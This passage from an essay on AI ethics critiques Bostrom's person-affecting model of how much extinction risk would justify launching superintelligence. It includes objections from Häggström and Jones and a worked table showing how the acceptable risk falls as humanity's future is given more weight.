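Suppose a system would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% an average of 1,400 years each. Before anyone knew who would survive, everyone's life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as with a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody gets an average of 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simple model, launching either system is therefore equally good. He accepts this in a footnote, saying that the probability of doom can be taken more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model has the same feature, and that many people would want to treat the two risks differently.

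Critics find this damaging. Killing nearly 8 billion people so that 246 million others can live longer would be an atrocity, and anyone who gives even a little weight to humanity's continuation has a reason to think the gamble is worse, because the certain massacre leaves survivors who could rebuild. This is Parfit's comparison of the two wars, except that extinction is now a risk rather than a certainty. It is hard to see why we should agree to the gamble if we would never agree to the massacre.

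Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, but they can still favour launching at high risk, such as the 32% in the table. He also says that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue. That distinction may apply to a government that merely fails to stop AI developers, but not to a developer whose own system kills people. His best reply is that the gamble is more equal, because everyone shares the same fate, whereas in the massacre a few people gain centuries of life because everyone else has died. This is a real advantage, though someone who values humanity's future may not think it outweighs the risk of extinction.

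In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations, even though he chose which calculations to publish first. Häggström also argues that the models leave out what existing people want. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

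In response to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies separately. He also points out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future, so a focus on the living is closer to how governments already make decisions. He argues that the effects of people's concern for their families may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

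Bostrom tells readers that he is studying only one part of morality, which is reasonable. But the reply about families doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue, and it doesn't address consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery.

### How the acceptable risk falls

We can extend Bostrom's simple case to include humanity's future. This is an illustration, not one of his results. Suppose the continuation of humanity is worth *F* extra life-years for each person now alive, and that this value is the same whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. Without a launch, the total per living person is 40 + *F*. A successful launch gives 1,400 + *F*, and a failed one gives nothing. Launching is better if

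(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

If we count every future life-year in full and the population stays the same size, each additional year of human history adds one year to *F*. An *F* of 1,400 therefore represents 1,400 years of other people's lives at today's population.

| Value of *F* | One way to reach it | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
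| 0 | Only people alive now count | 97% |
| 460 | Future people count, but humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction each century | 73% |
| 1,400 | Humanity lasts another 1,400 years or so | 49% |
| 140,000 | Humanity lasts another 140,000 years or so | About 1% |
| 10 million | Humanity lasts about as long as Sagan assumed | 0.014% |

Giving future people less weight has the same effect as expecting a shorter future. Someone who expects humanity to last another 140,000 years, but gives future people only 1% as much weight as people alive today, also has an *F* of 1,400 and should accept a risk of up to 49%. Neither person-affecting views nor the total view supports that weight, but many people may use a similar one.

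Discounting makes it much less important whether a calculation includes future generations. At a discount rate of 3% a year, all future generations together add only about 15 years per living person, and including them lowers the acceptable risk from 44% to 30%.

So far, failure has meant that everyone dies at once. Suppose it instead meant that births stopped and everyone lived out their remaining 40 years. If *F* is zero, people should accept any risk of such a failure short of certainty, because those alive would lose nothing compared with never launching. If *F* is 140,000, the highest acceptable risk is about 1%, almost exactly the same as when failure kills everyone at once.

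If AI systems carried on after humans, failure would destroy less of the future's value. But even if their civilisation were worth half as much as ours, an *F* of 140,000 would give an acceptable risk of only about 2%.

The assumption that *F* stays the same matters more. If *F* is 140,000 without a launch and a successful launch would make humanity's future 10% more valuable, a risk of almost 10% would be justified. Jones gives an example in which AI halves the death rate for later generations too, which doubles the population of a world that lasts 10,000 years. If people don't discount the future, the acceptable risk is then close to 50%, because they would be risking one future for a chance at another worth twice as much. This is the best reason for someone who cares about the long run to take a large risk, but it assumes that the only choices are launching now and never launching. If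 people can get the same long future by launching thirty years later, when the risk is lower, they have much less reason to gamble now.
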